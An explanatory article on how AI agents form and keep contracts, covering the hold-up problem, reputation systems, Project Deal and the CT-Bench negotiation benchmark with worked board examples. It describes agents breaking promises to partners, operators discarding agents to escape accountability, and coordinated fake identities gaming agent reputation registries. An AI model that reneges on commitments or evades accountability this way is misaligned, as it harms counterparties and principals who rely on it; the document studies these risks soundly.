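# Contracts between AI agents: how they are made, what they cover and whether they are kept

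## Why is a promise between AI agents not enough?

A contract between AI agents is a recorded agreement, accepted by both agents, that states what each owes the other and when. An agent here is a language model (software that has learned from large amounts of text to write and reason in words) that takes actions towards a goal someone has set for it. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Agents already trade with each other. In *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long experiment at the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic, agents built on the company's Claude model negotiated over the belongings of 69 employees. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without going back to their principals for approval.

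Trade of this kind can leave both principals better off, but it often requires one side to give first and rely on the other's promise to do its part. People have long faced this problem, and there are reasons to think it is worse for agents.

### Acting for a principal

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, covers negotiations in which Claude acts for one person and another agent, possibly another copy of Claude, acts for someone else. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party, but "without representing their interests in the negotiation". Anthropic uses "principals" only for those whose instructions Claude should weigh and on whose behalf it should act. Claude should also take third parties' interests into account, but they have a weaker claim on it.

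*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) argues that, unless its principal says otherwise, an agent should pursue the principal's goals "selfishly" and cooperate with another agent only when both sides gain. Someone who gives an agent their banking details does not want it to donate the money to charity on its own initiative, however good the cause, or to accept a bad deal because the other side asked politely.

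The rule allows plenty of cooperation. If one person prefers apples and another prefers oranges, two agents that each serve only their own person will still arrange a swap. They can trade on the spot, so neither has to trust the other. Trust becomes necessary when one side has to deliver before the other.

### Paying the builder first

Suppose a client wants a house that will be worth $150,000 to her when it is finished. Building it costs the builder $80,000. They settle on a price of $100,000, and the builder wants the money in advance. Three things can happen:

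| Outcome (gains in thousands of dollars) | Client | Builder | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Client pays, builder builds | +50 | +20 | +70 |
| Client pays, builder keeps the money and builds nothing | −100 | +100 | 0 |

Both gain from the exchange. But once the builder has the money, he can make $20,000 by building or $100,000 by not building, so he keeps the money if nothing else matters to him. The client can predict this. She would rather have no deal than lose $100,000, so she does not pay, and they miss out on the $70,000 they could have shared.

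The table is a numerical case of what the economic historian Greif (2000), in *The fundamental problem of exchange*, calls the one-sided prisoner's dilemma, or game of trust. He holds that exchange is always sequential, with one party acting before the other. A lender parts with money before the borrower repays, for example, and a worker may finish the week before the employer pays the wage. In his model, unless the second party has some way to commit itself, the only equilibrium is one in which no exchange takes place. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, where nobody can do better by changing only their own choice, though the result can still be bad for everyone, as it is here.

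Economists call the client's situation the hold-up problem. In the narrow textbook form, the builder stops work with the walls half up and asks for another $60,000, rather than disappearing. The client has already spent $100,000 and half a house is no use to her, so she is better off paying and losing $10,000 overall than refusing and losing the full $100,000. Wyse and colleagues apply the term more widely, to any exchange in which one side gives something up early and benefits later, and this wider sense is the useful one for agents.

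The client cannot rely on the builder's word alone, for a reason Thomas Hobbes gave in 1651 in *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan*. Whoever performs first "has no assurance the other will perform after", because words are too weak to restrain avarice and ambition unless people fear some power that can compel them. Game theorists would call the builder's assurance cheap talk, a message that the sender gives up nothing by sending and that does not bind the sender to anything. An honest builder and a dishonest one can both say "I will finish by June", so the sentence does not help the client tell them apart. Cheap talk can work when neither side gains by misleading the other, as when one driver waves another through to avoid a collision. It fails when the speaker gains by being believed and then doing something else.

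Both parties to an agreement can face the builder's problem at once. If two strangers agree to post each other goods on the same day, each does better by keeping their own parcel, whatever the other does, and if both reason that way neither receives anything. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party does best for itself by not cooperating, but all end up worse off than if all had cooperated. Even binding promises may not be enough here if each side makes its own separately. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that puts language-model agents into such games, cites a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that unilateral commitments to make side payments do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. This is one reason to want a contract that both parties accept rather than two separate pledges.

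An agreement is non-binding if each party can go back on it without losing anything beyond the deal itself. It is binding if a court, a penalty, or software that moves the money automatically enforces it, either by making the terms happen or by leaving a party worse off for breaking them. A party that fails to do what it agreed on time commits a breach, which papers on agents often call defection. Any penalty above $80,000 would be enough to deter the builder if it were certain, because keeping the money would then leave him with less than the $20,000 he earns by building.

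The client does not need to be certain either. She stands to gain $50,000 or lose $100,000, so going first makes her money on average if the chance that he will build is more than two in three. Her decision therefore depends on how likely she thinks he is to build, as well as on what binds him. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers of many agents interacting, makes the same distinction: a commitment prevents a party from backing out or leaves it worse off if it does, and the commitment becomes credible when others believe the party will follow through.

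The equilibrium may not predict how players actually behave. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) reviews experiments with Colored Trails, a board game in which players trade coloured chips to cross coloured squares. Wyse and colleagues later based CT-Bench, their game for language models, on it. In one version of Colored Trails, a player could hand over all, some or none of the chips it had promised. In equilibrium, no player keeps such an agreement. Yet in preliminary trials against people, a program that played the equilibrium strategy usually failed to reach its own goal and scored badly. A different program, which used data to predict how far people would honour their agreements, outscored human players in Lebanon, the United States and Israel. The payoffs show when a player would gain by breaking a promise, but experiments are needed to find out how often a given player does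 so, and language models may not behave like either the equilibrium program or the people.

### Why the usual supports may be weak

People do pay builders in advance, because a builder who cheats faces later consequences that the table leaves out. Courts can order damages, neighbours talk, and the builder loses later jobs. Greif treats all of these as ways of linking past conduct to future reward. He says that anyone relying on one of them must first explain what the sanction is, who learns of the breach, who imposes the sanction and why they bother, and why the offender does not flee.

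A promise from an AI agent may be weak because the agent can escape the consequences of breaking it. Its operator can copy it, shut it down, or restart it under another name. *CoopEval* gives three conditions for repeated dealings to sustain cooperation among self-interested players: they must not know when the dealings will end, they must be able to see enough of each other's past conduct, and they must be likely to play again. A new name hides an agent's past conduct, and an agent whose operator will shut it down after the job may know when its dealings will end.

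The builder's figures show how a free change of name can make cheating pay. Suppose that after each honest job he has a 90% chance of another on the same terms. Honest work is then worth $200,000 to him over time ($20,000 divided by 0.1), while cheating once, after which nobody hires him, is worth $100,000, so he builds. If he can take a new name for free and find clients as easily as before, cheating brings him $100,000 today and a 90% chance of the same $200,000 future. That is worth $280,000 in total, more than he would make by staying honest.

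Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) develop a fuller model of the same choice in *Tempting the Agent*. Their agent gains business as its reputation grows. At each point it can keep working honestly, or take part of the value clients have entrusted to it and restart from a worse position. It does better by staying honest when the future earnings it would lose by stealing, plus the cost of re-entering the market, exceed what it could take. But a better reputation also attracts larger sums, which increases the amount it could steal. The model is theoretical, and they apply it to any market with replaceable identities, including markets with human sellers. They think AI agents are a bad case because a firm that misbehaves faces lawsuits, exclusion and lasting damage to its reputation, whereas whoever controls an agent can drop it and replace it cheaply.

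Identities and ratings can be cheap to fake. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined ERC-8004, a system of public registries where agents receive identities and clients leave feedback on them. It runs on blockchains, ledgers that many computers maintain together without a central operator. By 13 May 2026, the three blockchains they studied held more than 170,000 registered agents and over 150,000 feedback records. The researchers classed 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as part of coordinated groups of fake identities. Without those reviewers' feedback, 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of rated agents, respectively, had no valid feedback left. Making or ruining a reputation cost a median of five and a half cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two.

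These figures come from a new market that may also be rather empty, since only 3% to 15% of registrations came with a valid file and a live address for a service. The study did not count broken deals, but it does show that a client who checked those ratings before paying an agent in advance would have learned very little. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) identifies a related gap, the lack of any sure way to tell one agent from thousands of structurally identical ones, which lets bad actors use swarms of clones to evade reputation systems.

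Giving an agent a permanent name might not be enough to make it keep its promises. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out that an agent may have no single future self, since its operator can branch it into several copies or train it further. If the agent doesn't particularly care about the reputation of its successors, the prospect of future dealings gives it less reason to behave well now. But copying can also help cooperation, because two agents that know they are near-copies may predict each other well enough to cooperate without reputations. Perrault and Wilder add that current models' dispositions to cooperate are not very stable, and that changing how a task is framed can alter their behaviour dramatically. A model that behaves well in one setting may therefore not keep its promises in another.

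An agent is not a legal person, so anyone seeking damages in court must find a person or company behind it. The court must also be able to establish what the agents agreed. Wyse and colleagues think a contract is useful mainly because it gives an outside authority a record that both sides have seen and approved. If a known company is behind an agent, many of the usual ways of holding people to their promises work again, because the company has assets and a reputation to lose. The worry is greatest for agents with no identifiable person or company behind them. Wyse and colleagues argue that a promise from such an agent can only count as cheap talk.

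### Agreements reached, good agreements and agreements kept

Whether agents reach an agreement, whether the agreement is a good one and whether they keep it are separate questions. In Project Deal, the agents did well at reaching agreements, making 186 deals, but less well on the quality of those deals. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In parallel runs of the market, Anthropic gave some participants a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Participants still rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is the middle.

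A "good" agreement can mean one that divides the gains evenly or one that achieves all the gains possible. The bike sale at $38 was worse for the seller and better for the buyer by the same amount, so the two principals together lost nothing. The second snowboard was a different kind of failure, because it may have gone to someone with little use for it. An agent that cares only about its own principal has a direct reason to avoid missing possible gains, but not to avoid dividing them unevenly.

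Project Deal offers almost no evidence on whether agents keep their agreements. Anthropic had promised participants that the exchanges would go ahead, and the employees, who worked in the same office, brought in the goods and swapped them in person. No agent ever had to choose whether to perform. Where software carries out the terms automatically, a high rate of performance may likewise reflect the software more than the agents' willingness to perform. A poor joint result may mean that the agents broke their word, but it may also mean that they never reached an agreement, or agreed on terms that missed most of the available gain.

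## How do two agents propose, negotiate and confirm a contract?

Decades before language models could negotiate, *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described how networked computers could share work through contracts without a central controller. A computer with a job to hand out becomes the manager of that job and announces it to the others. Those that are free and suitable send bids, and the manager awards the contract to the bidder it ranks highest. The winner can split the job and hand out parts of it in the same way, so one computer can be a manager and a contractor at once.

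Smith's example is a network that tracks vehicle traffic. Node 25 can process signals but has no sensors, so it announces that it needs signal data. It limits bidding to nodes with sensors in a particular area, asks each bidder for its position and a list of its sensors, and sets a deadline. Node 42 offers three sensors, and node 25 awards it a contract to use two of them. A contract forms only when the manager and the bidder choose each other, each by its own criteria. As manager, node 25 looks for a good spread of sensors across its area, while a sensor node prefers the nearest manager because communicating over a short distance causes fewer problems.

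Bids in this system are binding. A node that bids on several jobs may win them all, and then it has to queue them. Smith considered letting winners refuse, but that would have added at least one message per contract, and he wanted to keep traffic down. A node can refuse only when a manager skips the bidding and sends it a job directly. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can notice and announce the job again. The protocol has no defence against a contractor that cheats, because Smith assumed that all the nodes were cooperating on one problem.

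Agents with different principals need a clearer record of who owes what to whom. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defines a commitment as a relation between a debtor, who owes something, and a creditor, who is due to receive it. A commitment also includes the condition that would fulfil it and a group whose rules apply and which hears disputes. Singh writes this as C(x, y, G, p), meaning that x is committed to y, within group G, to bring about p. In the earlier example, x is the builder, y is the client, p is a finished house and G is the society whose courts would hear the case.

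The debtor can create a commitment by making a promise, but normally cannot discharge it (settle it) by announcing that the work is done, because Singh wants the condition checked against the world, not anyone's beliefs. A commitment can end without the house only if the builder cancels it, where the group's rules allow that, or if the client or the group releases him. A builder who has been released has not failed to perform, and a record that showed only "no house" would miss that important difference. Singh also lets a commitment pass to a new debtor or a new creditor.

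Wyse and colleagues point out that formal schemes of this kind often need human experts to translate a contract into logic. Language models can do the drafting themselves. *Agent Contracts*, a recent paper by Ye and Tan, uses the word "contract" more narrowly, for limits on how much time, money and computation an agent may use on a task. These limits are closer to a budget than to a negotiated agreement. Ye and Tan think penalties cannot work on disposable agents, so software stops an agent that goes over its limits. In CT-Bench, a game built by Wyse and colleagues, two agents with separate interests write a contract between themselves.

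### The rules of CT-Bench

Two players, Red and Blue, start in the top-left corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the bottom-right corner. They move one square at a time, horizontally or vertically, and give up one chip of a square's colour to enter it. The start and the goal are green, and the other squares are seven red and seven blue. Red begins with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue with 14 blue chips and 2 green ones. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and otherwise scores nothing.

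The shortest route takes six moves and uses six of a player's 16 chips. A player who finishes this way scores 70, so the highest possible joint score is 140. A chip is worth 5 points to any player who finishes, so giving one away usually just moves 5 points from one player to the other. The gains from cooperation come from giving a stranded player a chip it needs to reach the goal, which can raise that player's score from 0 to about 70.

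The benchmark has 80 boards. On the 20 independent boards, each player can finish with its own chips. On the 20 mutually dependent boards, neither can finish without exactly two chips from the other. On the 40 asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone, but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips. Red has the stronger bargaining position on these boards because it can score without a deal.

In one version of the game, players swap chips on the spot. In the version that produced the main results, they make Pay-for-Partner arrangements. Red might promise to pay for two of Blue's moves onto red squares if Blue pays for two of Red's moves onto blue squares. No chips change hands until a player tries to make one of those moves. The game then prompts the partner to honour the promise or refuse. The partner may also be unable to pay because it has run out of the right chips. A player who has already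 used its partner's help can therefore keep its own chips when its turn to pay comes.

Wyse and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Llama Maverick and Llama Scout from Meta, and the 235-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3. All date from 2025, so they are well behind today's best models. The main experiments used self-play, in which the same model runs both sides.

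Wyse and colleagues tell each model in its prompt that it is "a selfish agent who only cares about your own score" and should cooperate only if it will strictly benefit. They added this to discourage the models from being too generous. The prompt also lists a best route for the agent and one for its partner, with the chips each route needs. An agent therefore doesn't have to work out who depends on whom, and its results should reflect its bargaining more than its pathfinding.

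### From conversation to contract

The agents negotiate before either has moved or traded, so neither can demand better terms by exploiting resources the other has already used. Red always speaks first, and the agents then write to each other freely for up to eight turns. If they don't reach an agreement in that time, they play without a contract and can still make Pay-for-Partner arrangements.

An agent accepts by ending its message with the word "agree". Agents often say encouraging things about an offer while asking for something better, and a fixed closing word makes such replies harder to mistake for acceptance.

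A judge model then turns the conversation into a short record in JSON, a format that software can read. For a contract over squares, each entry lists a square, the colour of the chip, the player who gives the chip and the player who receives it. The giver and receiver are Singh's debtor and creditor, and the game software acts as his group by applying the terms. The record identifies which offer in a long conversation became the deal, so the software can carry it out without interpreting anything. The judge is always Qwen-3-235B, which is also one of the six players.

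Each agent then sees the record and answers yes or no, with a reason. The contract takes effect only if both say yes. This protects them if the judge has summarised the conversation wrongly, and gives each a last chance to withdraw. It is probably a weaker check on whether the deal makes sense, because the published prompt for this question includes the rules of the game and the summary, but not the board layout that the prompts for moves and trades include. An agent could notice that the summary differs from what it agreed to, but miss that both agents were wrong about the colour of a square.

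CT-Bench does not let agents renegotiate a contract once play begins, and Wyse and colleagues leave that for future work. The agents can create and discharge commitments, but they cannot cancel them or release each other from them, as Singh's account allows. Agents in other experiments form contracts differently. In *CoopEval* they propose contracts and vote on them, and in ContractSim they negotiate with suppliers.

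### The negotiation on board 24

Wyse and colleagues published a full negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1 on board 24, a mutually dependent board. The negotiation took six of the eight turns, and the agents spent much of that time correcting each other about the colours of the squares. The map below shows the colours they settled on. Rows and columns are numbered from 0, so (2,0) is the third row and first column. The agents never discussed the six squares marked with a dash.

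| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | start (green) | blue | – | – |
| Row 1 | blue | red | – | – |
| Row 2 | red | blue | – | – |
| Row 3 | blue | red | blue | goal (green) |

Red opened by correctly saying that each player needed the other's chips, but its terms contradicted each other. It offered to supply a red chip for Blue to enter (1,0) and asked Blue to supply a blue chip for Red to enter the same square, which can only be one colour.

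Blue noticed that something was wrong with (1,0), then made mistakes of its own. It described (2,0) as blue and, a few lines later, as red. It planned its own route as if (3,2) were green and the goal red, although in the same message it gave both squares the correct colours on Red's route. It also said it could reach the goal alone by a longer path, which is impossible on a mutually dependent board. Blue rejected the offer and asked for red chips at (2,0) and (3,3), plus a green chip.

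Red agreed that Blue didn't strictly need its help, even though Red's prompt showed that it did. Red's new offer repeated Blue's errors. Red would pay a red chip at the goal, where only a green one works, and a green chip at (3,2), which is blue. If Blue had signed, it would have owed Red three blue chips, and its planned route would have stopped at (3,1), a red square that nobody had promised to pay for. Blue would then have needed a Pay-for-Partner promise from Red, which Red could have broken.

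Blue found the gap by checking its route square by square. It moved the second red chip from the goal to (3,1), moved the green chip to the goal, and said it would finish alone if Red refused. Red restated all six terms and wrote "agree", and Blue did the same. Under the final contract, Blue pays for Red to enter (0,1), (2,1) and (3,2), and Red pays for Blue to enter (2,0), (3,1) and (3,3).

If the colours on the map are right, the terms work out like this:

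| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spent on its own moves | 2 red, 1 green | 3 blue |
| Chips spent on the other player's moves | 2 red, 1 green | 3 blue |
| Chips left | 10 red | 8 blue, 2 green |
| Score | 70 | 70 |

This is the highest possible joint score, divided evenly. The green chip that Blue insisted on evened the exchange at three chips each. Without it, Red would have finished with 75 points and Blue with 65. Blue's claim that it could manage alone may have helped it get that chip. The transcript doesn't show whether Blue was bluffing or had misread its position.

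Red should need only two blue chips to reach the goal on a mutually dependent board, but its agreed route crosses three blue squares, as does every other route through the squares the agents discussed. Either Red missed a route with fewer blue squares elsewhere on the board, or one of the colours is still wrong. Missing such a route would not have lowered the joint score, because any six-move route uses six chips, whoever supplies them. But a wrong colour could have left a player with a signed contract for the wrong chip and unable to reach the goal.

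This negotiation shows that when terms list individual squares, an agent can correct them by checking the list against its route. It also shows that an agent may accept a false statement from the other side even with the right information in front of it. Wyse and colleagues chose to publish this one negotiation, so we can't tell from it how often agents make or repair such mistakes.

### How often the agents sign

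CT-Bench offers three kinds of contract. Two are tile-level contracts, which name the squares for which one player pays the other's entry cost. The game turns one of these into code and leaves the other in plain language. The plain-language version has no summary or final yes-or-no question, because the game keeps the whole conversation as the contract. The third kind, an outcome-level contract, transfers points when a player reaches the goal. The table gives the percentage of Pay-for-Partner games in which the agents formed a contract.

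| Model | Outcome-level | Tile-level, code | Tile-level, plain language |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 73 | 85 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 54 | 57 |
| Llama Maverick | 90 | 91 | 95 |
| Llama Scout | 90 | 91 | 93 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 91 | 86 | 94 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 99 | 82 | 96 |
| Average | 92 | 80 | 87 |

The overall average is 86%. Wyse and colleagues report a much lower average of 67% for Haiku 4.5, although its three rates in the table average 64%.

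The two tile-level contracts start with the same kind of negotiation, but all six models signed the coded one less often. The gap is 12 percentage points for GPT-4.1, the only model that played each board five times instead of once. The final question may explain this by stopping some deals that agents had accepted in conversation, though the smaller gaps could be chance. Agents signed outcome-level contracts most often, even though these also go through the final question, probably because two numbers are easier to agree on than a list of squares.

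A high acceptance rate does not necessarily show good judgement. GPT-4.1's 100% rate includes the independent boards, where a contract cannot leave both players better off than they would be alone. At least one agent therefore had nothing to gain by signing, and its instructions were to ignore the other player in that case. Haiku 4.5 may have followed those instructions more closely. At least one player can finish alone on 60 of the 80 boards, and Haiku sometimes gave this as its reason for refusing. On an asymmetric board, for example, one copy playing Red told the other that it had "no rational basis" to negotiate.

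### Tactics and information

Wyse and colleagues listed ten negotiating tactics and used another model, GPT-5 mini, to look for them in the conversations. Some are meant to get the facts right, such as counting the chips for each square or checking the other player's route. Others pressure the other player through an extreme opening demand, an ultimatum, a reminder that few turns remain, or an accusation of unfairness. The list also includes appeals to fairness, gradual concessions, flat refusal, and arguing that the other player is the more dependent one.

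The models used different arguments. Haiku 4.5 appealed to fairness in 74% of contracts, compared with 39% for the other models. In one exchange it called its opponent's earlier claim "intellectually dishonest". In 17.5% of contracts, the two Llama models argued that the other player depended on them, compared with 54% for the rest.

Wyse and colleagues compared tactics by net points in outcome-level contracts, which are the points a player will receive if its partner finishes minus the points it has promised to give if it finishes itself. Players who used deadline pressure came out 1.3 points ahead on average on mutually dependent boards, but usually came out behind on asymmetric boards. When Red gave an ultimatum on an asymmetric board, it came out 7.4 points ahead. The ultimatum may not have caused that lead, because the agents chose their own tactics and Red has the stronger position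 on those boards whatever it says.

A negotiation on board 53, again between two copies of GPT-4.1, shows how a weaker player can make its position worse. Blue said it needed one red chip, and Red asked for 20 points, the maximum allowed. Blue offered 5, and Red came down to 18. Blue then proposed 15 but said in the same message that it would accept 18 if Red refused. Red refused, and Blue signed at 18, with nothing due from Red in return.

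Speaking first may help too. Red, which always speaks first, got about 60% of the points under negotiation even on independent and mutually dependent boards, where neither side has the stronger position. With coded tile-level contracts, the agents split the points almost equally, even on asymmetric boards.

In all these games, each agent could see the other's position. Wyse and colleagues also ran a version with GPT-4.1 in which neither player could see the other's location, goal, chips or best route during the negotiation. On asymmetric boards, Red's average advantage in outcome-level contracts was 12.9 net points when both players could see this information and 5.1 when neither could. Red apparently demands more when it can tell how badly Blue needs help. Whenever both players finish, the extra 7.8 points come from Blue, so an agent in a weak position has good reason not to reveal its principal's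 circumstances.

The effect was much less clear elsewhere. In tile-level contracts on asymmetric boards, Red led by 0.45 squares with full information and 0.2 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. On mutually dependent boards, agents that could see each other's position agreed equal terms less often than agents that could not (70% against 75% for points, and 70% against 95% for squares), but neither difference was statistically significant. Wyse and colleagues suggest that an agent may bargain harder once it knows that the other side needs the deal as much as it does.

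## What is the difference between paying for actions and paying for completion?

CT-Bench lets two agents choose between tile-level contracts, which cover particular moves, and outcome-level contracts, which pay out when a player reaches its goal. Software enforces both, but only a tile-level contract guarantees that the help is given. Under an outcome-level contract, the software guarantees a reward if the help succeeds.

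### The terms and how the software enforces them

When the receiver in a tile-level contract tries to enter a listed square, the software pays for the move with one of the giver's chips of the listed colour. The giver cannot object, though it could under a Pay-for-Partner arrangement. The receiver doesn't have to use the square, and if it takes another route, the giver keeps the chip.

A giver can still fail to pay if it has run out of the right chips. It then immediately scores 0, even though the missing chip is worth only 5 points. Players are unlikely to run out of their own colour, since they start with 14, but they have only two green chips each. Under the contract on board 24, Red owed Blue a green chip for entering the goal and needed its other green chip to enter the goal itself. If Red had stepped back onto the green start square along the way, it would have had only one green chip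 left and could not have done both.

An outcome-level contract sets only how many points Red gives Blue if Red finishes and how many Blue gives Red if Blue finishes. Each amount can be anything from 0 to 20. At the end of the game, the software deducts the promised points from the finisher's score and adds them to the other player's. A player that never finishes owes nothing. A finisher always has at least 20 points, so the cap keeps either score from falling below zero.

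This contract gives a player's partner a reason to help, because the partner earns points if the player finishes. But it does not commit the partner to helping, so a player that needs a chip must still rely on a Pay-for-Partner promise, which the partner can refuse to make or keep.

### When both players need help

The rules are simple, so we can calculate when that reason is strong enough. The scores below come from those calculations, not from games that the models played.

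On a mutually dependent board, for example, each player might have a six-move route that includes two squares of the other's colour. If both help, each uses four chips on its own moves and two on its partner's, and scores 70.

Suppose Blue has paid for both of the moves Red needed help with, and Red has not yet paid for either of Blue's. If Red pays, both players score 70. If Red refuses, it keeps two more chips and scores 80, while Blue is stranded and scores 0. Without a contract, a player that cares only about its own score will therefore refuse. Under a tile-level contract that lists all four squares, Red can't refuse, so both players score 70.

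Under an outcome-level contract, Red can still refuse to help Blue. Suppose each player has promised to give the other y points on finishing. Red's own promise doesn't affect its decision, because it will owe those points once it finishes, whether or not it has helped Blue. Red gains y points if Blue finishes but loses 10 by giving Blue the two chips it needs, so helping leaves Red better off only if y is more than 10.

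| Points each player promises on finishing | Red's score if it pays both chips | Red's score if it refuses | Blue's score if Red refuses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 70 | 80 | 0 |
| 10 | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| 15 | 70 | 65 | 15 |
| 20 | 70 | 60 | 20 |

Equal payments cancel out when both players finish, so agreeing on 20 points each leaves them with the same scores as agreeing on 10. The larger payment makes refusing less attractive and gives a stranded player some compensation.

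A deal of 10 points each is therefore slightly too small. In one negotiation that Wyse and colleagues quote, GPT-4.1 proposed exactly this on a mutually dependent board and called it a "fair contract". The deal treats the players equally, but a player that has received its help and still owes both chips scores 70 whether it hands them over or keeps them, and the models were told to cooperate only if they strictly benefited. Once the player has handed over one chip, it has a reason to hand over the other, because it would give up 5 points and gain 10 when Blue finishes. The agents could have solved the problem without losing any points by agreeing on 11 points each.

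Large payments carry a risk if the partner might fail for some other reason. Suppose the players have promised each other 20 points, Red pays both chips, and Blue then gets stuck through its own mistake. Red finishes with 70 points, gives 20 to Blue, receives nothing and ends with 50. With a tile-level contract, Red would have kept all 70.

### When only one player needs help

Suppose Red can finish an asymmetric board alone in six moves and score 70, while Blue needs one red chip to finish and scores 0 without it. If Red gives Blue the chip for nothing, Blue uses only five of its own chips for its six moves and scores 75, while Red's score falls to 65. The joint score doubles from 70 to 140, but Red has no reason to help because it loses 5 points.

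If Blue promises to pay p points on finishing, Red scores 65 + p by helping and Blue scores 75 − p. Both do better than without a trade if p is above 5, up to the rules' limit of 20. Each additional chip Blue needed would raise the minimum payment by 5 points. Even at the limit, Red gains only 15 of the 70 extra points the trade produces, while Blue gains 55. Blue would have to pay 40 to split the gain equally, so the cap protects Blue, the weaker player.

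The same arithmetic applies to the negotiation on board 53, where Blue needed one red chip. If both players' routes take six moves, the offers work out like this:

| Offer | Blue pays on finishing | Red's score | Blue's score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Red's opening demand | 20 | 85 | 55 |
| Blue's first offer | 5 | 70 | 70 |
| Blue's second offer | 15 | 80 | 60 |
| Final deal | 18 | 83 | 57 |

Red was right to reject Blue's first offer. It would have given the players equal scores, but it only covered the cost of the chip and would have left Red no better off than it would be alone. An offer of 6 would have been enough to make helping worthwhile, so Blue paid 12 points more than it needed to. Blue still gained 57 points from the deal and Red gained 13, although the contract looks very one-sided if one compares only the payments, which were 18 from Blue and 0 from Red.

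The agents agreed that Blue would pay if it finished "with my assistance", in Red's words. The final record can state only who finishes, who pays and how much, so it omits that condition. This makes no difference on board 53, because Blue cannot finish without Red. On a board where Blue could finish alone, it would owe the 18 points even if Red had done nothing.

The stronger player can also propose terms that hurt itself. In a sample proposal that Wyse and colleagues publish, a player that can finish alone offers to give its partner 2 points if it finishes and asks for 5 points if the partner does. If the partner needs one chip, the proposer ends up with 68 points whether it helps or refuses, 2 fewer than it would have scored with no contract.

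A tile-level contract can also fail to reward the stronger player because any chips it saves on its own moves go towards the other player's. Suppose Red, the stronger player, and Blue each agree to pay for one of the other's moves. Blue's score rises from 0 to 70, but Red still scores 70 because it spends five chips on its own moves and one on Blue's, the same six it would have spent alone.

Red has to change its route just to break even. Its solo route includes no blue squares, so it has no use for a blue chip from Blue. If Red signs the swap and then follows its solo route, it pays for Blue's move, gets nothing back and scores 65.

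Red comes out ahead only if Blue pays for more squares than Red does. Blue's best route on this board has four blue squares, one red square and the green goal, and Red can follow the same route. In each deal below, Red pays for one of Blue's moves.

| Squares Blue pays for | Red's score | Blue's score | Equivalent payment in points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 5 |
| 2 | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | 15 |
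| 4 | 85 | 55 | 20 |

The two kinds of contract can therefore divide the score in many of the same ways. But to get 85 points from a tile-level contract, Red has to notice that its most profitable route is one it could never complete alone. With an outcome-level contract, it can keep to its own route and ask for 20 points.

### What triggers a payment and what it transfers

The two contracts differ in two respects at once. A move triggers the transfer in a tile-level contract, and the thing transferred is a resource, a chip. In an outcome-level contract, reaching the goal triggers the transfer, and the thing transferred is score. Other combinations are possible:

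| Trigger | Transfers a resource | Transfers score |
|---|---|---|
| An action | Tile-level contract: a chip when the partner enters a named square | For example, 6 points each time a player pays for its partner's move |
| An outcome | For example, spare chips when a player finishes | Outcome-level contract: up to 20 points when a player finishes |

Points arrive at the end of the game, too late to get a stranded player moving again as a chip can. But they can reward a player that doesn't need more chips, such as Red on an asymmetric board. If Red earned 6 points for each of Blue's moves that it paid for, it would have a reason to help and would keep the points even if Blue later got stuck.

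Wyse and colleagues did not test either of the mixed forms. If agents do better with one of the two contracts tested, the cause could be what triggers the transfer, what is transferred, or how hard the terms are to write.

Writing the terms is harder when each action has its own price. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), a paper on agents that share their rewards, notes that payments for individual actions require a plan for every combination of actions in every situation, which it calls burdensome. Its alternative is to give one agent a stake in another's future results. In CT-Bench, if the players use whole numbers of points, each has 21 choices, which makes 441 possible outcome-level contracts. Each player has seven squares of the other's colour to consider, so a tile-level contract could cover any of 16,384 sets of squares, even without the green ones.

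A longer list also leaves more room for mistakes. If the agents list the wrong square, the software supplies no chip where the player needs one, and the player is back to relying on a voluntary promise. A partner that earns points when the player finishes has a reason to help at any square, including one neither agent considered during the negotiation.

### When contracts should lead to the best joint result

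*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) studies binding transfers of reward between agents that agree to them voluntarily. The agents decide in advance what triggers a transfer, which can be an action.

The two strangers who post each other goods show how such a contract can work. Suppose each values the other's parcel at $30 and their own at $20. If both post, each gains $10. If only one posts, that person loses $20 and the other gains $30. Without a contract, neither has a reason to post.

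Now suppose they sign a contract under which anyone who keeps their parcel while the other posts must pay the other $30. A person who keeps their parcel now gains nothing at best. A person who posts gains $10 whether or not the other does, because the payment covers the loss. Both therefore have a reason to sign, both post, and neither has to pay the other.

This contract puts a price on keeping the parcel but does not forbid it. In an earlier version of the research, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), a contract cannot be broken, because agents remain free to act as they like and the transfers follow automatically. This differs from committing an agent to particular actions, although a high enough price can have much the same effect.

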